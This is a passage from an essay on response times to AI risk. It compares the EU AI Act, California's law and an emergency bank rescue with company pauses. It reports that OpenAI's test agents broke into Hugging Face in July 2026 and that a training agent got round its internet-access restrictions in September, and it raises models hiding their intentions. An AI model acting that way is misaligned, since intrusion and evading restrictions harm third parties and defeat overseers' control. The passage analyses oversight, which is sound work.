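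The Act had effects before then. Developers' legal duties began in August 2025, and some companies had started preparing earlier. Other legislatures have been quicker. California's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models took effect in January 2026, about a year after it was introduced, although the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. In an emergency, legislators can act much faster. The US Congress passed a $700 billion rescue of the financial system 18 days after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. A legislature can therefore act in less than the five years the EU took when its members disagreed about the problem and saw no emergency.

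Companies can respond faster because fewer people have to agree. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. Axios reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

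The announcement came a little over five weeks after the attack began. The pause may have started earlier, so that is an upper limit on how long OpenAI took to decide on it. But the attack had ended about a week before OpenAI recognised its own agents' part in it. If D is the three days of the attack and R is the nine days from its start until OpenAI found the likely culprits, D/R is about a third. The attack was therefore sudden for OpenAI, however smoothly its agents' abilities had improved.

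OpenAI moved faster in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and that OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to other incidents from the summer, so the five days may not be a true response time. If they are, OpenAI's experience from July and the controls it had added since could have helped.

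Neither pause shows how a company would respond if its competitors kept going and the evidence was less clear. An attack on another company is hard to ignore, but a model that had become slightly better at hiding its intentions might not cause any incident.

The median time a model has held first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index is about seven weeks, which gives a rough idea of how quickly knowledge about the best model goes out of date. That is longer than OpenAI took to announce its first pause, but much shorter than any of the laws took. It is also shorter than the eleven weeks that METR had access to Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. METR partly avoided the problem because the data covered models that Anthropic had not yet released.

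The leading model can change every seven weeks without AI changing in kind that often. At Epoch's recent rate of 14 points a year, the record rises by about two points in seven weeks, and one model can overtake another by less than that. A regulator whose rules apply to any model above a set level of ability need not care which model leads, but one who has to approve each new model separately would need to finish each approval in a few weeks or fall behind.

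People can shorten some responses by deciding in advance. Davidson thought that AI companies would be tempted to use each new model to speed up their research. He thought they would be more likely to hold back if they had already made specific commitments to pause that outsiders could verify. When a warning came, a company with such a commitment would not have to start debating whether to pause. It would still have to recognise the warning, which took OpenAI nine days in July even though another company had publicly reported the attack.
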